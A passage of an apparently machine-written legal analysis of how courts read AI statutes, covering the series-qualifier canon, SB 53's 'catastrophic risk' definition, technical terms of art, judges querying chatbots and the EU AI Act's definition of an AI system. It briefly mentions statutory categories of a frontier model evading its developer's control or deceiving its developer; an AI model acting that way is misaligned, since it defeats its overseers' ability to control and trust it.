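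The Court quoted the canon from a treatise by Scalia and Bryan Garner, who was Duguid's lawyer. Garner argued that the sense of the words should prevail, because a number generator produces numbers and does not store them. The Court admitted that the combination sounds odd in ordinary speech, but noted that by 1988 the Patent Office had issued patents for devices that used a generator to store numbers for later calls. Duguid objected that such a device also produces numbers, so "store" would add nothing. The Court replied that a device might use a generator to choose the order in which it stores numbers from an existing list, and that Congress may have been repeating itself to be safe. The Court gave the surplusage canon very little weight here, though it relied on it heavily in *Pulsifer*.

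The consequences of Duguid's reading probably mattered more than the comma. Almost every modern cell phone can store and dial numbers, so under his reading an owner whose phone sent an automatic reply could have owed $500 for it. The Court wrote that this reading would "take a chainsaw" to problems Congress had meant to address with a scalpel.

Justice Alito agreed with the result but thought the canon had little to do with it. He listed sentences that defy it, such as "On Saturday, he relaxes and exercises vigorously", where "vigorously" modifies only "exercises". He then took up Sotomayor's example, a teacher's rule that students must not complete or check homework "using online homework-help websites". Readers apply the phrase to both verbs because they know teachers want students to do their homework. If the rule said "incinerate or check", the grammar would be the same, but no reader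 would apply the phrase to "incinerate". Alito called the strength of a canon "an empirical question".

The majority replied that the sentences on Alito's list were structured differently from the autodialer definition. This is true, but it does not answer his point about the homework rule, whose structure the majority chose itself. Crews (2021) concluded in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon* that Alito's intuitions were "exactly right".

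After the decision, the autodialer restriction covered very little, because companies usually call people whose numbers they already have. *Supreme Court Sides With Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban* (Levenson, 2021) predicted the next day that the decision would significantly reduce class actions. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit narrowed the definition further by holding that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves, so a device that only picks the calling order at random does not qualify. Neither decision affected the act's separate ban on artificial and prerecorded voices.

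Duguid warned that number generators were becoming obsolete, and that a law tied to them would become obsolete too. The Court answered that his quarrel was with Congress. A court could give the same answer if an AI statute defined its subject by one method of building models and that method became obsolete.

### How ordinary readers treat the phrase

Researchers had already begun to test the canons on ordinary readers. In *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) recruited 4,500 people through an online survey platform and analyzed the answers of the 4,430 who passed their checks. Some participants read sentences from an imaginary law, some read nearly the same sentences presented as a company's rules, and the rest read sentences with made-up words. Participants answered up to 22 questions on different canons, but the main analysis used only each person's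 first answer, so that earlier questions could not influence it.

One sentence was "In parking area A, people may park cars, mopeds, and trucks on weekends". Participants chose whether the weekend limit applied to all three vehicles or only to trucks. Other versions put a comma before "on weekends" or changed "trucks" to "food trucks". The researchers estimated that between 73% and 77% of readers applied the limit to all three vehicles, depending on the version. Neither change made a significant difference. A separate group of 122 law students who had not yet taken a course on legislation also preferred to apply the limit to all three, although the comma did affect their answers.

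With made-up words, the answers no longer differed significantly from chance. That fits Alito's view better than the majority's, because a preference produced by grammar should also have appeared with nonsense nouns. In the realistic versions, participants probably relied on what they knew about parking rules. The evidence is thin, however, because all the realistic versions were about parking, and in the legal setting an average of about 67 people answered any given question first.

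In a larger experiment, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Martinez showed 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers the wording from 180 real cases in which a judge had preferred one canon to another. About three-quarters of participants tended to agree on one reading, and the courts had chosen that reading in four cases out of five. The cases covered more than trailing phrases, but the result suggests that rival canons cause less trouble once readers see the actual wording. Chen (2025), however, argues that looking for the canon that matches majority usage is futile, because the conceptual problems in choosing between rival canons are almost impossible to resolve.

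### Sixty deaths in six incidents

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives the full definition of "catastrophic risk", and the New York State Legislature uses the same words. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two harms. The first is that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, and the second is "more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property". The words "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following" come directly after "property", with no comma. The list covers the three kinds of conduct described earlier: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, conduct without meaningful human control that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or assault, and evasion of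 the developer's or user's control.

Suppose a poisoner learns from a frontier model how to make a nerve agent and releases it in six cities over several months, killing ten people each time. If each release is a separate incident, the two readings give different results.

| What happened | If the phrase limits only property damage | If the phrase limits both harms |
|---|---|---|
| One release kills 60 people | Within the definition | Within the definition |
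| Six releases kill ten people each | Within | Outside |
| Six releases cause $200 million of damage each | Outside | Outside |
| Sixty patients die after a model gives them bad medical advice | Within | Outside |

The definition concerns future risks, but it also affects what a developer must do after people have died. Both acts require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The other kinds of critical safety incident involve stolen model weights, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer, and none of them fits the poisoner. Whether a large developer must report the six attacks, and whether it can be fined (up to $3 million in New York for a repeat violation), could therefore depend on what "arising" modifies.

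Professional readers have already described the sentence in different ways. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts "in a single incident" after a comma at the end, where it seems to cover both harms. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), labels the deaths (a) and the damage (b) and puts the single-incident requirement inside (b). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* omits that requirement and lists the kinds of conduct as further alternatives to the deaths and the damage, so a model's help with a weapon would be enough by itself. These are summaries for busy readers, but they show how easily the sentence can be read in different ways.

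Both sides have grammatical arguments. A state attorney general could point out that there is no comma like the one that helped Facebook, and that each harm has its own number and description, like the players in the baseball example. California precedent offers some support too. In *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), the state's Supreme Court held that "for purposes of punishment" modified only "transfer" in a list of measures against police officers that ended with "transfer for purposes of punishment". A developer could answer that both harms depend on the same verb, "contribute to", and that deaths can arise from an incident as naturally as damage can.

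The list of conduct should settle the question in the developer's favor. The list modifies the word "incident", so if the single-incident requirement limits only property damage, the list does too. Murder and assault would then appear in the definition only as ways of damaging property. Any risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths would be catastrophic, whatever the model did, so the bad medical advice would count. An attorney general cannot avoid this result by applying the list to both harms and the single-incident requirement only to property damage, because the words form one continuous phrase.

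A California judge would probably also read the committee's analysis. It describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and reports that amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". That suggests lawmakers wanted every catastrophic risk to involve conduct of the listed kinds. The committee's paraphrase, "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", omits the incident, so it doesn't support either reading.

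If the phrase covers both harms, the attorney general's best remaining argument is that the 60 deaths arose from a single incident. Neither act defines "incident", but the statutory phrase refers to one involving a model "doing" something, and the model's part was to help make the nerve agent. If it did that once, in one conversation that led to one batch, all the deaths arguably arose from that event. The developer would reply that anyone reading the news would count six attacks. That reply would be stronger if the poisoner had gone back to the model for more help before each release.

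## Do courts give technical words their engineering meaning?

The disputes so far have been about grammar, but others are about a single word that specialists use in their own way. In everyday speech, a coach trains an athlete, while in machine learning, training means adjusting the numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. A statute cannot define every such word, because each definition uses other words and the drafter has to stop somewhere. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model partly by the computing power with which it "was trained", but does not define "trained".

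Courts presume that an undefined word has its ordinary meaning, but they also presume that a term of art keeps its specialist meaning. The outcome therefore depends on whether the judge accepts that the word is a term of art in the statute.

### Tomatoes, night shifts and telephone equipment

In the spring of 1886, John Nix and his partners imported tomatoes from the West Indies. The Tariff Act of 1883 imposed a 10% duty on vegetables but let fruit in free. The customs collector in New York charged the duty, and the importers sued to get it back. Their lawyer read out dictionary definitions of "fruit" as the part of a plant that contains the seed. He also called two witnesses who had sold fruit and vegetables for 30 years, but neither could say that the words had a special meaning in the trade.

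In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court held that, without evidence of a trade meaning, the words "fruit" and "vegetables" in a tariff act had their ordinary meaning. Justice Gray wrote that judges already know that meaning and use dictionaries only to help their memory. He accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But because people eat tomatoes at dinner with the soup, fish or meat, and not as dessert, the Court upheld the duty on them as vegetables.

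In *Nix*, Gray gave the botanists' meaning no weight because the tariff was a law about commerce. A merchants' meaning would apparently have counted if the witnesses had shown that merchants used the words in a special sense. Lawyers often cite the case as showing that common sense prevails over science, but that summary leaves out the role Gray apparently allowed for trade usage.

Employers had a specialist meaning for "working conditions". The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women whose jobs need equal skill, effort and responsibility and are "performed under similar working conditions". Corning Glass Works paid its male night inspectors a higher base wage than its female day inspectors, and argued that day and night were different working conditions. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a layman might well think so. But companies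 that scored jobs to set wages, a practice called job evaluation, used the phrase to cover a worker's surroundings, such as fumes and toxic chemicals, and the hazards of the job, but not the time of day.

The evidence for the technical meaning was unusually good. Congress's first draft mentioned only equal skills, and employers complained that this was too vague. Corning's own representative explained the four factors of job evaluation to committees of both houses, and Congress then wrote them into the bill. Corning's job evaluation plans also rated day and night inspection as equal. But a sponsor of the bill had told the House that "difference in shift" would count as a working condition. The Court gave more weight to how the phrase entered the bill than to the conflicting explanations of individual legislators and committees. Corning could still have justified extra pay for night work by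 proving that the reason was something other than sex.

A specialist meaning can also be broader than the everyday one. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a provision that denies the federal telephone regulator jurisdiction over "charges, classifications, practices, services, facilities, or regulations" for telephone service within a state. The federal commission wanted state regulators to follow its rules on depreciation, which spread the cost of equipment over the years of its use and so affect what customers pay. Its side argued that the listed words referred only to what customers are charged for particular services. The Court held that "charges", "classifications" and "practices" were terms of art that accountants and regulators often used for depreciation as well, so the states kept control. AI laws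 that mention "cost", another word with an accounting sense, raise a similar problem.

### What it means to "access" a computer

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate in a police database for about $5,000. The offer was an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. The act defines this as using authorized access to obtain information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain".

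In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), both sides agreed that "so" referred to a way of obtaining the information. The government argued that it covered every circumstance of the search, including its purpose. Van Buren argued that it referred only to the method the definition already mentioned, using a computer that one may access. On his reading, an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X commits a crime by getting into Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a bad reason. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, agreed with Van Buren and reversed his conviction.

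The government argued that any ordinary speaker of English would think Van Buren had exceeded his authorized access. Barrett replied that the statutory definition controls, and that it also fits the understanding of an "appropriately informed" speaker. In computing, to access something is to enter a system or a part of it, such as a file or a database, so exceeding authorized access means entering a part that is closed to the user. She added, quoting the treatise by Scalia and Garner, that when a law addresses a technical subject, "a specialized meaning is to be expected".

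Her evidence came from dictionaries. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court cited six for the computing sense, three of them specialist works on computing. Only one, from 1980, was published before Congress wrote the definition in 1986, and the latest is from 2008. A judge looking up "fine-tuning" to interpret a 2025 law might likewise accept a dictionary published some years later.

Justice Thomas, dissenting with Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito, asked what an ordinary reader would think. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride, and Thomas saw no reason to treat a database differently. He also argued that the meaning of "access" did not settle the case, because "entitled" and "authority" are not computing terms, and whether someone is entitled to do something depends on the circumstances. This is a fair criticism of the dictionary evidence, but the majority's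 reading depended much more on the word "so" and on the fact that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

Barrett described the test as whether the gates are "up or down" for a user. She declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract or workplace policy can be one too, and the computing sense she adopted does not settle that question.

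### Triggers and diagrams

Federal law defines a machinegun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically", without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock replaces a semiautomatic rifle's stock, the part that rests against the shoulder, and lets the rest of the gun slide. Recoil pushes the rifle back, releasing the trigger, and the shooter's forward pressure on the front grip then pushes the trigger into his stationary finger. A rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with about 180 for a professional sport shooter without one. After a gunman with bump stocks killed 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) reversed its earlier position and classified the devices as machineguns.

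In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case about bump stocks, the two sides accepted the same 1933 dictionary definition of an object's "function": the mode of action by which it fulfils its purpose. They disagreed about whose action mattered. Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, looked at the trigger itself. He reproduced six drawings of a rifle's trigger assembly from a friend-of-the-court brief and linked to an animation. The drawings and animation show the trigger releasing the hammer, the disconnector holding the hammer back after the shot, and the trigger moving forward to reset. A bump stock speeds up this cycle, but the trigger still completes it for every shot, so each shot takes a separate "function".

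Thomas also reasoned that even if there were only one function of the trigger, the rifle would not fire "automatically", because the shooter must maintain the right forward pressure with his other hand.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, thought that "function of the trigger" meant what the shooter does to start the gun firing. Her historical evidence was better than the majority's. The president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934, explained that a machinegun keeps firing after "a single pull of the trigger". House and Senate committee reports used similar words. At oral argument, Cargill's lawyer could cite no evidence from 1934 for the mechanical reading.

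In *Corning Glass*, an industry witness's testimony to Congress was among the Court's main reasons. The *Cargill* majority did not rely on such testimony at all, partly because judges now give committee hearings less weight than they did in 1974. The testimony was also less helpful to the *Cargill* dissent than it first appears. The same witness said that with a pistol the shooter must release the trigger and pull it again for the second shot. With a bump stock, the trigger does release between shots, although the recoil causes this rather than the shooter's finger.

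In *Cargill*, the majority took definitions from a general dictionary and applied them in detail to how the gun worked. Nobody showed that gunsmiths used "function of the trigger" in a special sense, so the case is not really about a term of art. Engineering can therefore decide a case even when every word in the definition has its ordinary meaning, as long as the definition describes a mechanism.

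The definition of a frontier model counts arithmetic operations rather than measuring abilities. If a distilled model matched a frontier model's abilities after far fewer operations, the state could argue that legislators would have seen no difference between the two. Justice Alito conceded that the Congress that defined machineguns would not have seen any material difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock, but he found the text clear. Justice Thomas wrote that Congress could have defined machineguns by their rate of fire. A court could likewise reply that the legislature could have defined frontier models by what they can do.

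### When an unfinished thing has the name of the finished one

A year after the Court read a technical definition narrowly in *Cargill*, seven justices read another broadly in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires dealers in "firearms" to obtain licenses and run background checks, and manufacturers and importers to mark each gun with a serial number. It defines a firearm to include any weapon, "including a starter gun", that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile with an explosive. The definition also covers the "frame or receiver" of such a weapon, the part that houses the firing mechanism. In 2022 ATF applied these rules to some kits of parts and some unfinished frames. People sometimes call the unmarked guns and kits "ghost guns" (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*,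 2025).

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the challengers argued to the U.S. Supreme Court that a gun kit is not yet a weapon. Justice Gorsuch drew on linguistics to answer that "weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for something that people make. Speakers usually identify such things by their intended function, so they sometimes use the noun before the thing is finished. An author may call an unfinished manuscript her novel, and someone may say he bought a table at IKEA when it still needs hours of assembly. One kit, sold as "Buy Build Shoot", contained every part needed for a pistol, and a person who had never seen the kit before assembled the gun in 21 minutes.

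Gorsuch also relied on the statute's treatment of starter guns as weapons. A starter gun, which fires blanks at races, cannot fire bullets until someone alters it. An amateur with ordinary tools can make the change in less than an hour, so Gorsuch used that as a measure of what "readily" allows, and the kit easily met it. He applied similar reasoning to a frame that needed only some plastic tabs removed and a few holes drilled.

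The challengers' best argument was that Congress had mentioned a "combination of parts" in other definitions, such as the one for silencers, but not in this one. Gorsuch accepted that this definition was narrower but saw no proof that it excluded every kit. He also noted that ATF had for decades treated some unfinished frames as firearms. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, but they may still treat the agency's long and consistent practice as evidence of what the law means. In *Cargill*, ATF's past practice counted against its new rule because it had found on more than ten occasions that bump stocks were not machineguns.

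The decision is limited because the challengers had to show that ATF could not regulate any kit, so a single kit covered by the statute was enough to defeat them. Gorsuch wrote that few people would call a pile of unfinished logs a table, and he left the harder kits for later cases.

"Model" is also an artifact noun. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, thieves copy its weights when exactly 10^26 have been used, and someone is hurt as a result. SB 53 requires developers to report certain thefts of a frontier model's weights. The developer would argue that this was not a frontier model, because the act defines one as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The state could answer that the act's definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has started to train a frontier model and intends to use enough computing. That wording seems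 to treat a model as a frontier model before training is complete, much as the starter gun showed that some unfinished weapons were weapons. The state's argument is reasonable, but it would be harder to win than *VanDerStok*, because "weapon" had no numerical threshold.

### What makes a court choose the specialist sense

The specialist meanings that courts accepted all came from the field that the law regulated. Employers used job evaluation to set wages, and depreciation was part of telephone regulation, but botany had no such connection to customs duties. In an AI statute the relevant field is usually machine learning. This is less certain for a law on hiring software, for example, where personnel managers may have their own meaning for a word like "selection".

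Judges disagree about whether a statute's technical subject is enough reason to give its words their technical meaning. Barrett's approach in *Van Buren* depends on the subject, even though the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who uses a computer. Thomas would have asked what an ordinary reader understood. The disagreement should matter little for the frontier-model acts, which bind a handful of companies that employ many engineers, but it could matter a great deal for a chatbot law that binds shops and schools. Their owners have not learned the vocabulary of machine learning, and a court may hesitate to fine them for misunderstanding a technical term.

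The specialist meaning also has to exist. Employers across many industries accepted a definition of "working conditions", but the witnesses in Nix offered no such definition. In machine learning, which is a young field, engineers broadly agree on what a model weight is but use "agent" and "open" in several ways. If respected experts for each side use a word differently, a judge has no settled meaning to adopt and will probably return to ordinary usage or to the purpose of the act.

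A record of how the word entered the bill helps, at least in courts that consider such records. California courts do, so a developer or the state could cite hearing testimony and the work of the expert group on frontier AI that the governor convened before SB 53 passed. An AI company that told legislators in 2025 that a term meant one thing would, like Corning, have trouble arguing the opposite in court.

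### Where a judge would look for "training" and "fine-tuning"

A judge would begin with the statute's definitions, even when they depart from engineering usage. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data used for training. It defines "train" to include testing, validating or fine-tuning a system. Engineers keep test data out of training, because a model that has already seen the test questions will do misleadingly well on them. Under AB 2013, however, testing a system with that data counts as training it. SB 53 has no such provision, and a developer could argue that the Legislature knew how to include testing when it wanted to.

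| Term | Everyday meaning | Meaning in machine learning | California's statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching a person or an animal | Adjusting a model's weights, usually with data | Undefined in SB 53; AB 2013 adds testing and validating |
| Fine-tuning | Small final adjustments | Further training of a model that already works, often on narrower data | SB 53 counts it toward the threshold but does not define it |
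| Model weight | None | A number that training adjusts and that affects the output | SB 53 defines it in the engineers' sense |

Courts next look at the act's other provisions. A shop owner who gives a chatbot written instructions and a price list may say that she has trained it, though its weights have not changed. SB 53 defines a model weight as a parameter that is "adjusted through training". Since courts presume that a word keeps one meaning throughout an act, that phrase is good evidence that "training" in SB 53 has its engineering meaning and does not cover what the shop owner did.

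Published standards can confirm such a reading. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international standard for AI vocabulary, describes training as a process that determines or improves a model's parameters using training data. A standard does not bind a court unless the law adopts it, but it is more persuasive than a definition written for the lawsuit because it shows that specialists agreed on a meaning before the dispute began. General dictionaries will help less because many will give only the everyday sense of "fine-tuning" or a one-line technical definition that leaves out the disputed case.

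Parties can also call experts to testify about how people in a field use a word, as the merchants did in *Nix*. An expert may not tell the judge what the act requires, because courts treat the meaning of a statute as a question of law. Patent courts have more experience with expert evidence about usage because they regularly interpret technical language. In *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), a patent on a drug for multiple sclerosis specified a "molecular weight", which chemists can calculate in at least three ways. The trial judge believed the expert who said that a chemist would understand which one the patent meant, and the Supreme Court held that appeals judges must accept such a finding about usage unless it is clearly wrong. Teva nonetheless lost on remand because the appeals court still found the patent too unclear. A statutory measure of computing power could be similarly unclear if engineers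 calculate it in several ways.

On appeal, much of the technical material comes from friend-of-the-court briefs. One supplied the drawings in *Cargill*, and professors of linguistics and law filed another in *VanDerStok*. An AI company or an engineering society could file a brief giving its own view of what "training" means, and judges would have to take into account its interest in the answer.

### Asking a language model

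Some judges have begun to consult AI systems about the meaning of words. James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's yard, and a child was injured on it. His insurance covered "landscaping", and he and his insurer disagreed about whether that included installing the trampoline. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit decided for the insurer on another ground: Snell had stated in his application that he did not install playground or recreational equipment.

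Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but wrote separately. Dictionaries had not settled the question for him, so he had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and whether it included installing an in-ground trampoline. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot both answered that it could. Newsom proposed that judges might use such answers as one piece of evidence, alongside dictionaries, because language models learn from enormous quantities of everyday writing and their answers may therefore reflect how people use words. He acknowledged that models can produce false information, that they learn little from unwritten speech, and that litigants might try to manipulate them.

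Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he tried again with a phrase from the federal Sentencing Guidelines. The issue was whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. Newsom asked three models a question about the phrase ten times each. The answers differed in length and detail but had a common core, and he compared the variation to what one would expect from 30 human speakers.

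Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, two of the researchers behind the survey in *Pulsifer*, objected in *Artificial Meaning?* (2024) that a chatbot's answer is a conclusion, not data. A judge who searches a database of texts can count the examples and let the other side check them, but nobody can inspect the examples behind a model's answer. Jonathan Choi tested the models' reliability in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) and found that their answers to interpretive questions changed with the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer from the output.

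Developers have since replaced the models that Choi tested, and newer ones may be more consistent. Lee and Egbert's objection would remain, since a model could give the same answer every time and still offer no way to check it. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025), by Brandon Waldon, Nathan Schneider, Ethan Wilcox, Kevin Tobia and others, raises another problem. Companies shape a chatbot's answers after its initial training, so the answers reflect the company's choices as well as ordinary usage.

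A chatbot might help a judge find standards and papers to read on a term such as "fine-tuning". The chatbot's own answer would be weaker evidence, and relying on it would be especially awkward in a case about a frontier-model statute, because the company that built the chatbot may be the defendant or one of its competitors.

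## What counts as an AI system or a foundation model?

Under the California and New York acts, a frontier model must be a foundation model, and a foundation model must be an "artificial intelligence model". Most duties in the EU AI Act depend on whether a product is an "AI system", although general-purpose models have their own chapter. A company can therefore fall outside these laws, however much compute it used in training, if what it built is not AI as the statute defines it.

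Three lenders can serve as test cases. At the first, a clerk types in a spreadsheet formula that multiplies an applicant's income by 0.3, subtracts her debts and shows "refuse" if the result is negative. The second uses a credit score based on logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of an outcome. The third has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans.

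In logistic regression, a computer uses records of past loans to find the weights that best fit who defaulted. Suppose it finds z = −1 + 0.75 × (missed payments) − 0.25 × (income in tens of thousands of dollars), where the probability of default is 1/(1 + e^−z). An applicant with two missed payments and an income of $40,000 has z = −0.5, or about a 38% probability of default. The weights then stay fixed, and anyone could type the formula into a spreadsheet. The first two lenders both end up with a short formula, but the clerk chose her own numbers and the second lender's came from data. Several of the definitions depend on that difference.

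### The wordings and where they came from

Most of the definitions derive from the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its 2019 definition, reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Congress copied it closely in a 2020 act on federal AI research, now codified at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2022).

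In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and whose objectives may be explicit or implicit. The EU adopted nearly the same words in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, and California and New York shortened them. The definition in section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for 2019 has a different origin. Under it, artificial intelligence "includes" five kinds of thing, such as systems that can learn from experience and systems designed to think or act like a human.

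| Definition | Objectives | What the system does | Outputs named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Human-defined | Makes outputs; a second sentence describes how | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD (2023) | Explicit or implicit | Infers how to generate outputs | The same three and content, as examples |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Explicit or implicit | Infers how to generate outputs | The same four, as examples |
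| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Explicit or implicit | Can infer how to generate outputs | None |
| Section 238(g) | Not mentioned | Fits one of five descriptions, or something similar | None |

### Autonomy and adaptiveness

The OECD put autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." That sentence describes AI systems as a class and sets no test for any one of them. The EU moved both into the definition, where they look like conditions. An AI system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

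Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, which means that it goes on learning while in use. Adaptiveness is therefore optional, even though the items in the definition are joined by "and". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm this. If the Act had said "exhibits adaptiveness", it could have excluded most chatbots and the second lender's system, because developers usually fix a chatbot's weights before release and the second lender fixed its weights too.

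The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system requires autonomy, but this excludes very little. According to the European Commission, a system is autonomous enough if a person types in the inputs and the system produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. The clerk's formula arguably meets that test. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, asks whether any software would fail it, since all programs do something automatically.

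California and New York slightly changed the OECD's wording on autonomy, which could cause trouble. New York's bill defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy". The OECD meant that autonomy differs from one system to another. Read literally, the state wording requires a single system to change its own level of autonomy, so a developer could argue that a model whose autonomy never changes is not covered. The argument would probably fail, because it would exclude models arbitrarily and because the OECD text shows the intended meaning. Drafters could have avoided the problem by leaving the phrase out.

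### What "infers" excludes

The European definition depends mainly on the verb "infers". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons". It also names two kinds of technique that do count, machine learning and reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded.

The European Commission reads the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how a system is built. The question is then whether the system derived its method through an AI technique or a person wrote it. The clerk's formula is therefore outside the Act. The credit score seems to be inside, because a computer derived its weights from data, and the chatbot clearly is.

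The recital's second family makes the boundary harder to find. The guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI, although human experts supplied all their knowledge. Suppose the clerk replaced her formula with 200 linked rules taken from an experienced loan officer. A spreadsheet that executes the rules in a fixed order looks like ordinary software, while a program that searches them and chains them together to reach a conclusion looks like an expert system, even though both might give the applicant the same answer.

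### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The Commission had to issue guidelines on the definition because Article 96 of the Act requires them. It approved a draft in February 2025, the month in which the definition began to apply, and published it with the notice European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. It formally adopted the text in July 2025. The guidelines exclude four groups of systems that might otherwise seem to infer:

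- Basic data processing, such as database searches, ordinary spreadsheets, and dashboards that display sales without recommending anything.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a fixed rule.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.
- Systems that speed up established calculations, such as a machine-learning component that approximates the physics of clouds inside a weather model.

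The last group is hard to reconcile with the Act. A learned approximation of cloud physics is machine learning, which the recital names as a technique that enables inference. The guidelines accept that such systems can infer but state that they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that long use of a system may be a sign of this.

Another sentence in that passage excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Villalobos-Quesada concludes that the Commission probably meant software that speeds up the fitting of a regression, not the resulting regression model. The wording supports this, because the examples follow "optimisation methods" and the sentence excludes systems that accelerate those methods. The sentence matters most to the second lender, which could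 still argue that it excludes logistic regression itself and add that banks have used the method for decades.

The lender might instead rely on the exclusion for simple prediction, which covers any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". All the Commission's examples involve averages or similarly trivial estimates. A regression that weighs an applicant's income against her missed payments does more than that, but the Commission doesn't specify how much better than an average a system must be to fall outside the exclusion. Villalobos-Quesada, who works on a logistic-regression system that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire, notes that the criterion is undefined and finds no guidance on how to weigh the definition's seven elements together.

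The better view is that the credit score is an AI system. It learned from data, and the Act's own list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Logistic regression was a standard way to assess creditworthiness when the EU wrote that list, so leaving it out would exclude many of the products the entry seems to describe. The lender could answer that the entry would still cover newer scoring methods, but an applicant who is refused a loan has the same reason to want an explanation whichever method the lender used.

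The guidelines state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They also warn against applying the definition mechanically and say that no complete list of covered systems is possible. A national regulator would probably hesitate to fine a company that had followed them carefully, but a customer would have no such reason not to sue it.

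Linklaters lawyers wrote in Conventus Law's *EU* that the guidelines leave "plenty of grey" but that this may matter little in practice. They reasoned that the Act heavily regulates only a few uses, and that the sophisticated technology needed for those uses will often clearly be AI. They are probably right about most products, and the European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Credit scoring is an exception because it is heavily regulated but uses a simple, old technique.

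### The Digital Omnibus and the first European cases

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It appears to have left the definition of an AI system unchanged, since Villalobos-Quesada's paper, published in September 2026, quotes Article 3(1) in its original wording.

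The Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted Article 3(1) yet. The first questions about the Act came from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria, in a case between the phone company Yettel and a customer who had not paid his bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic billing fell under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the Sofia court's 17 questions, none of which is about whether billing software is an AI system. The court treats automated decisions and AI decisions as much the same thing in its questions, although a program that multiplies minutes by a price would fail the inference test.

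The same court sent a second set of questions in another Yettel case. The Court of Justice rejected them in December 2025 as "manifestly inadmissible" because the reference did not give enough information about why the answers were needed (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

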